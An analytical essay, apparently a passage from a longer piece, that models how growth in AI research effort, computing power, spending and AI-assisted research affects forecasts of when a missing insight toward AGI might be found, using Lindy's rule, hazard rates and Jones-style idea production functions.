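Spending on research has risen at a similar pace. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024. *The Information* reported that OpenAI's research and development costs were $6.7 billion in the first half of 2025. Only the 2025 figure includes wages, but even if wages had added $2 billion to the 2024 total, the yearly rate of spending would have nearly doubled.

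Wiblin puts the whole industry's capital spending on AI in 2026 at perhaps $600 billion. Most of that pays for data centres, and the companies expect to earn the money back by selling the use of them, so it is not research effort in any ordinary sense.

Davidson's spending assumptions from 2021 now look cautious. Epoch AI estimated that xAI's Grok 4, released in 2025, cost about $490 million to train, so developers passed his lower figure for 2036, $100 million, more than a decade early. If spending had grown steadily from the cost of GPT-3 to his higher figure, $100 billion, the largest training run in 2025 would have cost about $104 million, roughly a fifth of the estimate for Grok 4.

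He was too optimistic about prices, at least for now. His hundredfold fall in the price of computing between 2020 and 2036 works out to about 25% a year. According to Wiblin, the price fell by about 30% a year over the past decade, but the cost of renting an H100, a widely used AI chip from 2022, rose by half between December 2025 and July 2026. When prices rise, a research budget grows faster than the amount of research it can buy.

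Measuring computing power avoids that problem. Epoch AI's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (October 2026) estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. Even the slower rate is far higher than any recorded growth rate for papers or researchers.

| Measure | Period | Growth per year | Main weakness |
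|---|---|---|---|
| AI publications | 2013–2024 | 8.8% | Omits unpublished company research |
| AI patents granted | 2010–2024 | 29% | Counts applications of AI; grew only 8.2% in 2024 |
| NeurIPS submissions | 2020–2025 | 18% | One researcher can submit many papers |
| ICLR reviewers | 2025–2026 | 18% | One year; depends on recruitment rules |
| ICLR attendance | 2018–2026 | 23% | Depends on location and online access |
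| OpenAI employees | 2023–2026 | 113% | Includes everyone from sales to security |
| Computing power of AI chips sold | since 2024 | 150% | Most chips may serve customers, not research |

Choosing the right row matters more than refining the estimate within it. Davidson set his odds by comparing AI with the growth in researchers over the twentieth century, so the measures of people are the right inputs for his formula. Using the 150% figure for chips would require a matching benchmark for the computing power that earlier inventors used, and there isn't one.

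### What a headcount gets wrong

Many of the people in these counts are new to the field. A field that grows 20% a year doubles in less than four years, so about half its members have under four years' experience, even if nobody leaves. Conferences are already short of experienced people. NeurIPS had to recruit many first-time area chairs, who oversee reviewers, and Su and Su write in *Introducing ICML 2026 policy for self-ranking in reviews* that the pool of good reviewers has grown much more slowly than submissions. Newcomers can still help find a new idea, and may be less attached to the old ones, but in their first few years they also take up the time of the people who train them.

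Duplication also makes headcount a less useful measure of research effort. The growth model allows for it with the exponent λ, but a forecaster still has to notice when it gets worse. Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, in *What's New in ICML 2026 Peer Review*, complain of "thinly sliced contributions", large numbers of papers with small variations on one theme. Company secrecy also causes duplication. If one laboratory spends a year on an approach that fails and doesn't disclose it, its rivals may spend a year on the same approach.

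And much of the work in AI companies is not a search for anything fundamental. When Patel asked how Safe Superintelligence could compete with far richer companies, Sutskever replied that most of their money is for running models for customers. They also need engineers and salespeople, and have to assign many of their researchers to product features, so he said the difference in what is left for research is much smaller. Sutskever has an obvious interest in this argument, and Epoch AI's figures suggest that it did not fit OpenAI's computing budget in 2024, when research used more than twice as much computing as serving customers did. It may fit 2026 better, after two years of soaring demand.

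Other changes, such as higher pay, can make a headcount understate research effort. In June 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Pay on that scale can attract gifted people from physics, mathematics or finance, which makes the average recruit more capable. It can also result from several companies bidding for the same few hundred people, in which case research becomes more expensive but no more of it gets done. Dividing budgets by wages, as Bloom and colleagues did, avoids counting the added expense as growth, but it also leaves out any increase in talent that the higher pay bought.

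Each researcher also has far more computing power than before. If the number of researchers grows 25% a year and the computing power available for research grows 2.5-fold, computing power per researcher doubles every year. How much this raises effective effort depends on the weight given to computing power. If effort is a weighted geometric average of people and computing power, it grows 77% a year with equal weights and 44% a year if computing power has a weight of one-fifth.

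Nobody knows how much weight to give computing power relative to research labour, or whether a fixed weight makes sense. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, used data on four AI companies to estimate how easily one can replace the other. In their basic model, computing power and labour replace each other easily. In a second version, which accounts for the growing size of experiments near the frontier, they can hardly replace each other at all, so more of one is of little use without more of the other. Data on four companies over about a decade are too limited to show which version is right.

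Computing power probably has less weight in the search for a missing insight than in AI research as a whole, if Sutskever's examples of AlexNet and the transformer are a guide. Most university groups could now afford as many chips as those ideas needed.

The supply of new researchers may be about to shrink, at least in the United States. Undergraduate enrolment in computer and information science fell by more than 12% in the autumn of 2026, according to National Student Clearinghouse data reported in *Student enrolment in US computer science programmes falls as AI takes jobs* (Business Standard, October 2026). Over two years, enrolment fell by 18% in undergraduate programmes and 27% in graduate programmes. The graduate decline will affect research sooner, because the missing undergraduates would not have finished a doctorate until the 2030s. But most computer science students never do AI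 research, and those who most want to may be the least likely to change their plans. The data also don't cover China or India.

### What AI adds to the effort

A count of people leaves out any research that AI does. According to Anthropic, Claude now writes 80% of the company's code. Wiblin warns against reading too much into such figures, because coding is only one part of AI research, and staff spend a smaller share of their time on it as AI takes it over.

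Suppose coding takes up 30% of a researcher's week and AI makes it four times as fast. What used to be a week's work then takes 77.5% of a week, so the researcher gets through 1.29 times as much. Even if AI did all the coding instantly, the researcher would get through only 1.43 times as much. Larger gains require AI to speed up the rest of the job, such as choosing experiments and interpreting the results.

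Estimates of the actual speedup vary widely. In an April 2026 survey, Anthropic's employees put their own speedup at about fourfold on average. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, responded that he would radically shorten his forecasts if that were true. He estimated the speedup for AI research labour as a whole at about 1.7 times. In an experiment by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, programmers worked between 1.04 and 1.2 times as fast with AI. METR thinks this is too low, because programmers who expected AI to help them a lot were less willing to take part and risk having to work without it.

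Self-reported speedups deserve some suspicion. In an earlier METR experiment, published in 2025, experienced programmers took 19% longer with AI but believed afterwards that it had made them 20% faster. The tools have improved enormously since then, so AI no longer slows such programmers down, but they may still overestimate how much it helps.

If Greenblatt's estimate of 1.7 is about right, and AI contributed almost nothing two years earlier, then AI has added about 30% a year to the growth of research labour in the leading laboratories. The effect on the whole field is smaller. If a tenth of researchers work in those laboratories and the rest are only 1.1 times as productive as before, the field does 1.16 times as much work, which adds less than 8% a year over the two years. That is still a large addition to a growth rate of 10% or 20%.

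This labour may or may not help to find a new paradigm. ICLR's organisers think that current AI systems "have poor taste in research questions" even when their papers are correct. In preliminary tests by P-Zero Research, Claude Opus 5 matched human experts at research judgement, but only on tasks with answers that someone can check. Such tests are poorly suited to insights that most of the field has overlooked. However, a person with an unpopular idea can now ask AI to build and test it in a week, instead of having to persuade several colleagues to spend months on it. That might help neglected approaches more than crowded ones.

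### How much of the effort looks for the missing insight

Total research effort is the right input only if a constant share of it goes toward the missing insight. If that share changes, relevant effort grows at the growth rate of the total plus the growth rate of the share, provided both are continuous rates.

Suppose total effort grows at a continuous rate of 25% a year, somewhat faster than conference attendance, while the relevant share falls from 20% to 5% over six years. That fall is a continuous decline of about 23.1% a year, so relevant effort grows at 25 − 23.1, or about 2% a year. The table starts with 100,000 researchers.

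| Year | All researchers | Relevant share | Relevant researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100,000 | 20% | 20,000 |
| 2 | 164,900 | 12.6% | 20,800 |
| 4 | 271,800 | 7.9% | 21,600 |
| 6 | 448,200 | 5% | 22,400 |

The field more than quadruples, but the number of people searching for the insight rises by only 2,400. A forecaster who used the growth of the whole field would therefore expect the insight too soon. If the 25% growth were compounded annually rather than continuously, relevant effort would shrink by just under 1% a year.

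The numbers in this example are invented because nobody has measured the share, but several people who know the field well think it has fallen. Chollet told Patel in June 2024 that OpenAI had set back progress towards AGI by perhaps five to ten years, because its success had led companies to stop publishing their research and because language models had drawn nearly everyone away from other ideas. He recalled that around 2016 perhaps a thousand times fewer people worked on AI, yet progress was faster because they explored more directions. The factor of a thousand is surely an exaggeration, since the AI Index counts only about two and a half times as many publications in 2024 as in 2013, but his argument depends only on whether research has narrowed.

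Sutskever made the same complaint to Patel in 2025. He said scaling had worked so well that everyone began to do the same thing, leaving a world with "more companies than ideas by quite a bit". Both men run organisations that pursue alternatives, so they are likely to notice a shortage but also have a reason to stress it. Alexander has no such interest and does not think fast progress requires a new paradigm, but in the Astral Codex Ten post he agrees about the companies' incentives. He argues that the leading laboratories won't risk pursuing anything else while language models keep improving with more computing power.

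*A Narrowing of AI Research?* (2020), by Joel Klinger, Juan Mateos-Garcia and Konstantinos Stathoulopoulos, analysed the topics of AI papers on arXiv and found that their diversity had stopped growing, even as the number of papers rose. Work involving companies was less diverse and more influential than purely academic work, and it leaned towards methods that need a lot of data and computing power. The study predates ChatGPT, so it is better evidence that AI research can narrow than of how far it has narrowed since.

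A field's size alone might make new ideas harder to establish. In *Slowed Canonical Progress in Large Fields of Science* (2021), Johan Chu and James Evans examined about 90 million papers and 1.8 billion citations across 241 subjects. They found that when a field publishes more papers each year, a larger share of its citations goes to papers that are already famous. In electrical engineering, the most-cited 1% of papers received 8.6% of citations when the field published about 10,000 papers a year, and 16.7% when it published about 100,000. The list of leading papers also changed more slowly, and new papers were less likely to displace earlier work. Chu and Evans suggest that overloaded readers fall back on well-known papers, so a promising new idea never gets the attention it needs.

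If this result holds for AI, which has 258,000 publications a year, extra researchers could delay acceptance of the insight even if they help someone find it. But citations are an imperfect measure of progress. A field may grow large because it has found a productive method, and its researchers may then have good reason to cite the founding papers. The transformer is also an awkward case for the theory. It appeared in 2017, when AI researchers were already publishing more than 100,000 papers a year by the AI Index's count, and most of the field adopted it within a few years.

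AI tools may add to the narrowing. Qianyue Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus*, studied 41 million papers in the natural sciences. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who did not, but AI-assisted research as a whole covered a range of topics about 5% narrower. The study did not cover AI research itself, and a 5% contraction is much smaller than the fourfold fall in the example above.

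There is also evidence that the search for alternatives is more active than Chollet suggests. In the AI Index, only about 34,000 of the 258,000 publications from 2024 (13%) were labelled "generative AI". Research also continued in older fields that the language-model boom might have ended, with about 17,000 publications on evolutionary computation and 11,500 on logic and reasoning. However, the labels overlap, and much of the work under "machine learning" or "natural language processing" also concerns language models. Most of the rest consists of applications rather than attempts to find a new paradigm. Still, most AI papers come from universities, few of which can afford to train a leading language model, so their researchers have a reason to work on something else.

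Investors have also begun to pay for alternatives. Sutskever said in November 2025 that Safe Superintelligence had raised $3 billion. AMI Labs raised about $1 billion in March 2026, and World Labs, computer scientist Fei-Fei Li's world-model company, raised $1 billion in February. The total of about $5 billion is less than 1% of the industry's capital spending for 2026 alone, but this share understates the size of the search, because finding new ideas depends more on people than on data centres. At $2 million a year for a researcher and the necessary computing power, $5 billion would pay for 2,500 researcher-years. Some of the money will go on developing designs that the founders already have, which counts as a search only if those designs turn out to be wrong.

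The relevant share also depends on which insight is missing. If LeCun is right, the relevant researchers are those who study how machines can learn about the physical world, and the AI Index lists only about 5,000 robotics publications in 2024, or 2% of the total. If Sutskever is right and AI needs a better way to learn from few examples, someone at a large company trying to make reinforcement learning less wasteful could find it. A much larger share of current work would then count, including some that Chollet would consider part of the problem.

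Even a careful count of the relevant researchers might miss those who go on to make the breakthrough. The inventors of the transformer were working on machine translation, and a 2016 list of the researchers most likely to change the course of AI might well have left them out. This is a reason to give some weight to the whole field's growth, even if a forecaster believes most of the field is on the wrong track.

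The share can also rise again quickly. Alexander expects that if scaling ever stopped working, the laboratories would spend a few months trying the proposals for new paradigms that they already have. If the share in the example went back from 5% to 20% in two years while the field kept growing at the same rate, relevant effort would be 6.6 times as large as before. The trained researchers and computing power that now go into language models could therefore be moved to the search for a breakthrough, but the companies will not move them while language models keep improving.

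## How growth in effort shortens the wait, and what happens when growth stops

In an Astral Codex Ten post, Scott Alexander used Lindy's rule to estimate a median wait of nine years for the transformer's successor. Because AI research has grown since 2017, counting research effort instead of years makes all the post's dates earlier.

The illustrative calculations below use continuous growth rates and set λ to 1, which means that researchers do not duplicate one another's work. A continuous rate of 20% adds about 22% over a full year.

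### Lindy's rule on an effort clock

If research effort grows at a rate g, the total spent in the first T years of a search is proportional to (e^(gT) − 1)/g. With a Pareto exponent of 1, the search has a 50% chance of succeeding by the time this total doubles. The median wait, t, is therefore the time at which the total after 9 + t years is twice the total after nine:

t = ln(2 − e^(−9g))/g

The total has to rise by a third for a 25% chance, quadruple for a 75% chance, and grow tenfold for a 90% chance.

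| Growth in effort since 2017 | 25% chance within | 50% chance within | 75% chance within | 90% chance within |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0 years | 9.0 years | 27 years | 81 years |
| 10% a year | 1.8 years | 4.7 years | 10.2 years | 18.5 years |
| 20% a year | 1.2 years | 3.0 years | 6.3 years | 10.7 years |
| 30% a year | 0.9 years | 2.2 years | 4.4 years | 7.5 years |

Growth in research effort shortens the longest waits most, because later years contain far more research than earlier ones. At 20% growth, the median wait falls to a third of Alexander's figure, while the 90% point falls from 81 years to less than 11.

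In a field that has grown for a long time, the median wait approaches ln 2/g, the time the field takes to double in size, so the length of the search so far hardly matters. On an effort clock with 20% annual growth, Alexander's medians of sixteen years for an advance as large as deep learning and nine for one as large as the transformer become 3.4 and 3.0 years. A difference of only four months is hard to believe. A forecaster who thinks larger advances are much harder to find has to give them a lower exponent.

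The exponent matters more than the growth rate. Davidson thinks an exponent of one half is also plausible, and writes that the rule "another Y years" would then become about another 2Y. That figure is the reciprocal of the hazard rate, but the median wait is 3Y, because total effort has to quadruple before the chance of success reaches 50%. For the transformer's successor, the median is 27 years if the chance of success depends on calendar time, or 6.3 years if it depends on effort that grows 20% a year. With an exponent of 0.05, roughly what Davidson's central case implied for AGI in 2020, total effort would have to double twenty times, which takes about 68 years at 20% growth.

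### Whether advances keep arriving at regular intervals

The effort model produces the roughly constant gaps between advances that Alexander describes if every advance requires total effort to grow by the same factor. If that factor is four, a field whose annual effort grows at 20% a year makes an advance every 6.9 years. If annual effort stops growing just after an advance, the next one takes 15 years, the one after that 60, and the third 240.

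However, regular intervals are hard to combine with Lindy's rule. If advances arrive at random with a known average gap of nine years, the median wait for the next is 6.2 years no matter how long ago the last one came, whereas under Lindy's rule the wait lengthens with every year that passes without an advance. A forecaster who accepts Alexander's claim about regular gaps should estimate their length from past advances, but Alexander's list is too short and uneven for that.

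Lindy's rule gives what Alexander calls "a useful upper bound" on the wait only if the exponent is high enough. At 20% growth, the total effort since 2017 will be about seven times as large in nine years as it is now. An exponent of 0.35 gives a 50% chance of success over that range, and with any lower exponent the median wait exceeds nine years.

Some evidence also suggests that adding researchers may not keep the gaps constant. Lu, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion*, analysed 7.2 million computer science papers from 1990 to 2025. They treated each noun in the abstracts as an idea once it appeared in at least ten papers in two consecutive years, and counted the idea as dead after three years below that standard. New nouns multiplied after AlexNet and again after the transformer, and then their share declined. The number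 of nouns in use later fell below the ceiling the researchers had fitted to each cycle, and fell further after the transformer than after AlexNet.

Lu and colleagues also used the Gini coefficient to measure how unevenly papers were spread across keywords. The coefficient is 0 when every keyword has an equal share and 1 when a single keyword has everything. It stayed near 0.26 until 2017 and had reached 0.33 by 2025. They conclude that a successful paradigm uses up the variety of ideas from which its successor would come. If so, researchers who join a field after a breakthrough add less to the search for the next one than their number suggests.

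Nouns are a crude measure of ideas. A new name for an old method counts as the birth of an idea, and when a field adopts the vocabulary of language models, other words die out even if the methods they name survive. Lu and colleagues also accept that the years since 2022 are too few for a firm conclusion about the latest cycle. The three breakthroughs they use, dated to 2012, 2017 and 2022, are five years apart, which matches the regularity Alexander describes, but three dates are too few to settle the matter.

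### When the insight needs a fixed amount of work

Lindy's rule suits a forecaster who has no idea how much effort the insight will take. Suppose instead that someone knows the amount and it is equal to 40 years of research at today's level. The field will finish when its future effort adds up to that amount, which takes

T = ln(1 + 40g)/g

| Growth in effort | Years to do 40 years' work |
|---|---|
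| None | 40 |
| 5% a year | 22 |
| 10% a year | 16 |
| 20% a year | 11 |
| 40% a year | 7 |

The first few percentage points of growth save the most time. Going from no growth to 5% saves 18 years, while going from 20% to 40% saves only four.

Growth also makes the forecast less sensitive to mistakes about difficulty. If the insight needs 400 years' work instead of 40, a field of constant size takes ten times as long. A field growing at 20% a year takes 22 years instead of 11, because it does most of its work at the end. Estimates of difficulty may span several orders of magnitude, but the resulting waits differ only by a factor of two or three.

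With a fixed amount of work and 20% growth, five years of research reduce the wait from eleven years to six. Under Lindy's rule with the same growth, five more years of failure would raise the median wait from 3.0 to 3.3 years. The insight would appear to be about three years away for as long as the field kept growing and failing. A fixed amount of work is therefore a better assumption for known engineering work, such as building AGI once someone has found the insight, than for the search itself.

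### What a plateau does

In a field that has long grown at 20% a year, each year's effort is about a fifth of everything the field has ever done. When growth stops, the yearly effort stays the same but the total keeps rising, so each further year adds a smaller proportion. After t years on the plateau,

hazard rate = a × g/(1 + gt)

With an exponent of 1, the hazard rate is 20% a year when growth stops. It halves to 10% after five years and falls to 4% after twenty. The hazard rate takes 1/g years to halve, so it falls faster in a field that had been growing faster. A field that had grown at 10% a year would start at 10% and take ten years to reach 5%.

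When growth stops, all the research the field has done equals five years of work at its current size. Lindy's rule then applies to calendar time again, as if the search had begun five years earlier.

| Years from now | Exponent 1, 20% growth continues | Exponent 1, growth stops now | Exponent 0.2, 20% growth continues | Exponent 0.2, growth stops now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 63% | 50% | 18% | 13% |
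| 10 | 86% | 67% | 33% | 20% |
| 20 | 98% | 80% | 55% | 28% |
| 40 | over 99.9% | 89% | 80% | 36% |

The plateau in effort matters most to someone who starts out pessimistic. With an exponent of 1, the field will probably find the insight within ten years whether or not growth stops. With an exponent of 0.2, the field will probably find it within twenty years if growth continues, but probably not within forty if growth stops.

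Growth could also slow without stopping. If it fell from 20% to 5%, the hazard rate with an exponent of 1 would be 12% after five years and 7% after twenty, and would then settle at 5%. If effort began to shrink, as it did in the "AI winters" of past decades, the search might never succeed. With effort falling by 10% a year, the field's total research could at most triple from its level when the decline began, so the chance of ever finding the insight would be 67% with an exponent of 1 and 20% with an exponent of 0.2.

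If the insight needs a fixed amount of work, a plateau in effort only delays it. If effort grew 20% a year for five years and then leveled off, work that would take 40 years at today's level of effort would take about 17 years, compared with 11 if growth continued.

### Why growth might stop around 2030

In an essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast (2025), Patel argued that AGI will come either this decade or much later. The computing power used to train the leading AI systems had grown more than fourfold a year, and Patel thought this could not continue past 2030 because of limits on chips, electricity and the share of GDP available for training. Progress would then have to come mostly from better algorithms, where researchers would already have found the easy improvements, so Patel expected the probability of AGI arriving in any given year to fall sharply.

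Wiblin estimates the AI industry's capital spending in 2026 at $600 billion, which is about 2% of American GDP. If that spending doubled every year, it would reach $9.6 trillion in 2030, or close to a third of today's GDP. Only an industry that was already transforming the economy could raise that much.

The supply of researchers is also limited, though this limit may take effect later. Lu and colleagues found that AI's share of computer science publications rose from 40% in 2017 to over 55% in 2025, or about 4% a year. Of the 919,000 moves computer scientists made between subfields, 54% were into AI. Part of the growth in AI research has therefore come from the rest of computer science, and that source will run out. If AI's share kept growing at the same rate, it would reach 100% around 2040. After that, AI research could grow only as fast as computer science as a whole, unless it recruited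 more people from other disciplines.

Patel has since become more optimistic, and in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026) expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, before most of these limits would take effect. The older argument still applies for anyone who thinks an insight is missing and nobody will find it by 2030.

### How sharply the chances would fall

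How fast the yearly probability falls when growth stops depends on which input drives the search. If it is the number of researchers, which had been growing 20% a year, the hazard rate takes five years to halve. If it is the total computing power used so far, which had been growing fourfold a year, the hazard rate halves in about nine months. In Davidson's compute clock, only a training run larger than any before it counts as a new trial, so the hazard rate drops to zero as soon as the record stops rising. Patel's claim that the probability would "crater" was about computing power, which explains the strong word. A forecaster who agrees with Sutskever that new ideas need little hardware should expect a much gentler decline.

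Even for computing power, the decline would probably be gradual, because chips can keep improving after spending levels off. If the price of computing falls by 30% a year, as it did on average over the past decade, a constant budget buys about 1.4 times as much each year as the year before. The inputs are also unlikely to all stop growing in the same year. Researchers hired in 2029 will do much of their best work in the 2030s, and some ideas from the boom years will still be untested.

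The end of scaling could even help the search if, as Alexander expects, the leading laboratories then turned to alternatives to language models. Suppose that relevant effort has been growing at 20% a year, and that total effort then levels off just as the share of researchers working on alternatives quadruples. With an exponent of 1, the hazard rate jumps from 20% to 80% a year. After five years it is 16%, compared with 10% without the shift, and after twenty years it is 4.7%, compared with 4%. Moving researchers to alternatives therefore raises the hazard rate a great deal at first, but the rate stays high only if effort keeps growing.

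Alexander goes further and suggests a new paradigm would most likely continue from the point where language models stopped, and at the same pace. A forecaster could then extrapolate present trends and ignore the change of paradigm. This is plausible if the problem is that existing methods no longer turn computing power into better results, but less so if, as LeCun believes, language models always lacked a necessary ability.

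### The long tail in Davidson's forecast

In his forecast for 2100, Davidson assumed that the number of AI researchers would grow at 11% a year until 2036 and at 4.3% afterwards. The next table applies his researcher-year formula to that assumption and two alternatives. As before, the starting point is the end of 2020, and the chance of AGI by 2036 is 8% in every case.

| Growth in researchers after 2036 | AGI by 2050 | AGI by 2100 | AGI by 2200 |
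|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at 11% | 14% | 30% | 49% |
| Falls to 4.3% | 13% | 21% | 33% |
| Stops | 12% | 16% | 19% |

The slowdown barely changes the chance of a breakthrough by 2050, but it changes the chance by 2200 a lot. Davidson assigns such a low chance of success to each doubling of effort that losing a few doublings hardly matters. Over two centuries, though, a growing field goes through many more doublings than one that stays the same size.

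If growth stopped in 2036, this formula would put the median date about 420 million years away, because total effort would have to grow 44-million-fold for the chance of success to reach 50%, and a field of constant size adds only the same amount each year. That figure isn't believable, but it shows that a median can be a poor summary of a long-tailed forecast. The chance of success by a particular date, such as 2050, is more useful to a planner and depends much less on guesses about the distant future.

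### How much time AI assistance saves

*Do confident short timelines make sense?*, an online dialogue, tries to identify what people assume when they expect AGI very soon. One possibility it considers is that current AI is not very creative but doesn't need to be, because it will help human researchers build creative AI within a couple of years.

AI's help can be treated as a multiplier on researchers' effort. If the insight needs 40 years' work at today's level and effort is growing at 20% a year, AI would have to multiply everyone's effort by 16 immediately to finish in two years. Greenblatt estimated a multiplier of about 1.7 for the leading laboratories. Under Lindy's rule, much less help is needed because the insight may be close already. The chance of finding it within two years is 37% without help and 50% if AI multiplies effort by 1.7 from now on.

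Suppose that AI triples research effort once and then stops improving. In a field where effort grows at 20% a year, effort would have tripled anyway after (ln 3)/0.2, or 5.5 years. The field therefore reaches each later level of effort 5.5 years early, and the boost can never save more time than that. It usually saves less, because the field still has to do the work it would have done in those 5.5 years.

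A multiplier that keeps rising has no such limit. If AI's contribution doubles every three years, it raises the growth rate by 23 percentage points, from 20% to 43%.

| Work needed, in years at today's effort | 20% growth, no AI help | Help triples effort once | Help doubles every three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.9 years | 1.2 years | 2.3 years |
| 40 | 11.0 years | 6.5 years | 6.7 years |
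| 400 | 22.0 years | 16.6 years | 12.0 years |
| 4,000 | 33.4 years | 27.9 years | 17.3 years |

The single tripling saves more time if the insight is fairly close, because its full benefit comes at once. But the rising multiplier saves much more if the insight is far away, and the saving grows with the distance.

Likewise, only faster growth in effort raises the hazard rate permanently. With an exponent of 1, a single tripling of effort raises the rate from 20% to 60% a year, but it falls to 27% after five years and 22% after ten as total effort catches up.

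In a field that has stopped growing, a single tripling of effort cuts the time needed for any fixed amount of work by two-thirds, so work that would have taken 400 years takes 133. AI assistance would therefore matter most if the supply of researchers and money levelled off around 2030.

The multiplier might also rise because of the research it supports. If AI's help grew in proportion to the square root of all the effort so far, a field with 20% growth in human researchers would eventually have 40% growth in total effort. If the help grew in direct proportion to all the effort so far, the growth rate would keep increasing. Greenblatt and Patel discuss an extreme version of this feedback in the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Ryan Greenblatt*, where they consider whether AI could go from human level to tens of billions of superintelligences within about a year. Patel had long doubted it, expecting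 shortages of computing power and of data from human experts to slow the process.

That scenario begins with human-level AI, which by assumption cannot exist without the missing insight. So it cannot shorten the search for the insight, though it could greatly shorten what comes afterwards. The search can speed itself up only if AI without the insight is good enough at research to improve its successors.

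### Delays that more effort cannot shorten

Some of the wait does not depend on how many people are working. A new method may need several rounds of large-scale training, with researchers studying the results of each run before designing the next. Four six-month runs take two years, whether the field has 10,000 researchers or a million. More chips can shorten a run, but only up to a point, because the chips have to exchange results, and with enough chips, each sits idle for much of the run until results from the others arrive.

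In the Astral Codex Ten post, Alexander notes that five years passed between the transformer and ChatGPT, its first great commercial success. He says most of that time went to scaling up, which the industry has now done, so a laboratory willing to bet on a new paradigm in 2030 could quickly give it enough computing power to train models the size of a human brain.

Existing data centres would help, but researchers would still need to run experiments. Patel makes this point in the essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, using the example of reasoning models. The basic idea was to train a model on mathematics and coding problems whose answers a computer can check. That looks simple in hindsight, yet Patel counts two years between the launch of GPT-4 and OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1. (The first public version appeared after 18 months.) OpenAI already had abundant computing power, and it spent the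 time on engineering, debugging and discarding alternatives.

A fixed delay reduces the proportional benefit of faster growth. On the effort clock with an exponent of 1, raising growth in effort from 20% to 40% shortens the median wait for the transformer's successor from 3.0 years to 1.7. If two years of development must follow, the total wait falls from 5.0 years to 3.7.

Recognising a good idea also takes time. Lu and colleagues point out that for decades only a minority of researchers pursued the approach that now dominates AI, and they conclude that neither citation patterns nor peer reviews reliably identify the work that will start the next cycle. In their sample of 73,089 reviews from 2017 to 2025, reviewers' average confidence in their judgements fell from 3.9 to 2.9 on a scale of 0 to 5. They suggest that this is partly due to the influx of newcomers and the difficulty of matching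 papers with experts. If so, growth in the field slows the recognition of good ideas even as it speeds up their discovery.

The remedies could slow recognition further. Several conferences now require authors who submit more papers to review more. Lu and colleagues simulated this rule with 100 scientists, five of whom wrote far more than the others. Those five came to dominate the reviewing, and the accepted papers clustered around their tastes. The simulation assumes that reviewers favour work like their own, so it shows only that the rule could have this effect, not how large the effect is at real conferences.

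A constant recognition delay can slightly shorten the forecast wait. If the field always takes three years to recognise an important idea, the lack of a recognised successor to the transformer shows only that nobody had found one three years ago. With 20% growth, the last three years contain 54% of all the research since 2017, so with an exponent of 1 there is a 54% chance that somebody has already found the successor. The median wait until the field recognises it is 2.6 years, compared with 3.0 years without a delay, because the forecaster counts less effort as having failed. A recognition delay therefore postpones the expected date only if the delay is getting longer, or if the forecaster knows that nobody has the idea yet.

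## How much the answer depends on diminishing returns

Estimates of β range from about 0.2 for computer chips to 6 or 7 for corn, and nobody knows where the search for a missing AI insight falls in that range. How much this matters depends on how a forecaster estimates the progress the insight requires. The comparison below uses continuous growth rates and follows algebraically from Jones's idea production function, but it is not a published result.

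### Three ways to anchor the forecast

Suppose a forecaster believes that the field will find the insight once its stock of knowledge, A, has grown by a factor m. If research effort grows at a steady rate g, A grows at λg/β a year, so the wait is

(β ln m)/(λ g)

The table shows the wait if knowledge has to quadruple, λ is 1 and effort grows at 20% a year.

| β | Years until knowledge has quadrupled |
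|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.5 |
| 1 | 6.9 |
| 2 | 13.9 |
| 3 | 20.8 |

A forecaster who cannot tell whether β is 0.5 or 3 is therefore uncertain about the wait by a factor of six. The wait is just as sensitive to λ. If duplication lowered λ to 0.5, every wait in the table would double.

β drops out if the forecaster starts from AI's last comparable insight instead. Suppose researchers took eight years to find it while effort grew at 12% a year, and the next one requires knowledge to grow by the same factor. During the last search, ln A rose by (λ/β) × 0.12 × 8. If effort now grows at 25%, ln A rises by (λ/β) × 0.25 a year. Dividing one by the other gives a wait of 3.8 years for any λ and β. If ideas get harder to find quickly, knowledge grows slowly now, but it also grew slowly during the last search, so the last insight can have needed only a small rise.

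The 3.8-year estimate assumes that cumulative effort already grows in line with the new rate. If growth in yearly effort jumped from 12% to 25% on the day of the last insight, growth in cumulative effort would take some years to catch up. The wait would then be 5.9 years with λ at 1, or 6.6 with λ at 0.5. β would still make no difference, because the next insight needs cumulative effort to grow by the same factor as the last one did. The forecaster still has to judge whether the two insights are comparable, because the wait doubles from 3.8 years to 7.7 if the next one needs twice the rise in ln A.

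A forecaster can also take the odds from other fields, as Davidson did. Suppose that a 1% rise in knowledge has the same chance of success in every field. The hazard rate is then proportional to r (the ratio λ/β) multiplied by the growth rate of effort, so

AI's hazard rate = other fields' hazard rate × (AI's r / their r) × (AI's growth / their growth)

Davidson's calibration assumes the two values of r are equal, so only the growth rates remain in the calculation. If AI's r is higher, each year of AI research counts for more, including the past years that didn't produce the breakthrough. The next table shows his central forecast with different values of r and everything else unchanged.

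| AI's r compared with other fields | Chance of AGI by 2036 |
|---|---|
| Half as high | 5% |
| Equal | 8% |
| Twice as high | 11% |
| 4.5 times as high | 15% |

The last row compares an r of 1.44, an estimate for computer vision, with 0.32, the value that Bloom and colleagues' data imply for the American economy. A ninefold difference in r between the top and bottom rows only triples the forecast, because those failures count for more too.

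### Fourfold in what units

The values of r for computer vision and for the American economy may not be comparable. At the average rate since 1948, American productivity takes about 49 years to double. The efficiency of computer vision doubled about every nine months between 2012 and 2022, meaning that programs needed half as much computing power to reach the same accuracy. These two doublings seem unlikely to represent equal progress or to have had equal chances of producing a breakthrough. Davidson's assumption of equal returns is therefore mainly a way to avoid a comparison that nobody knows how to make, rather than a finding about AI.

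The choice of m has the same problem. Over those ten years the efficiency of computer vision rose roughly 10,000-fold, and by assumption the missing insight did not arrive. A forecaster who expects it after a fourfold rise in knowledge must be measuring knowledge by something other than efficiency, so a β estimated from efficiency does not apply.

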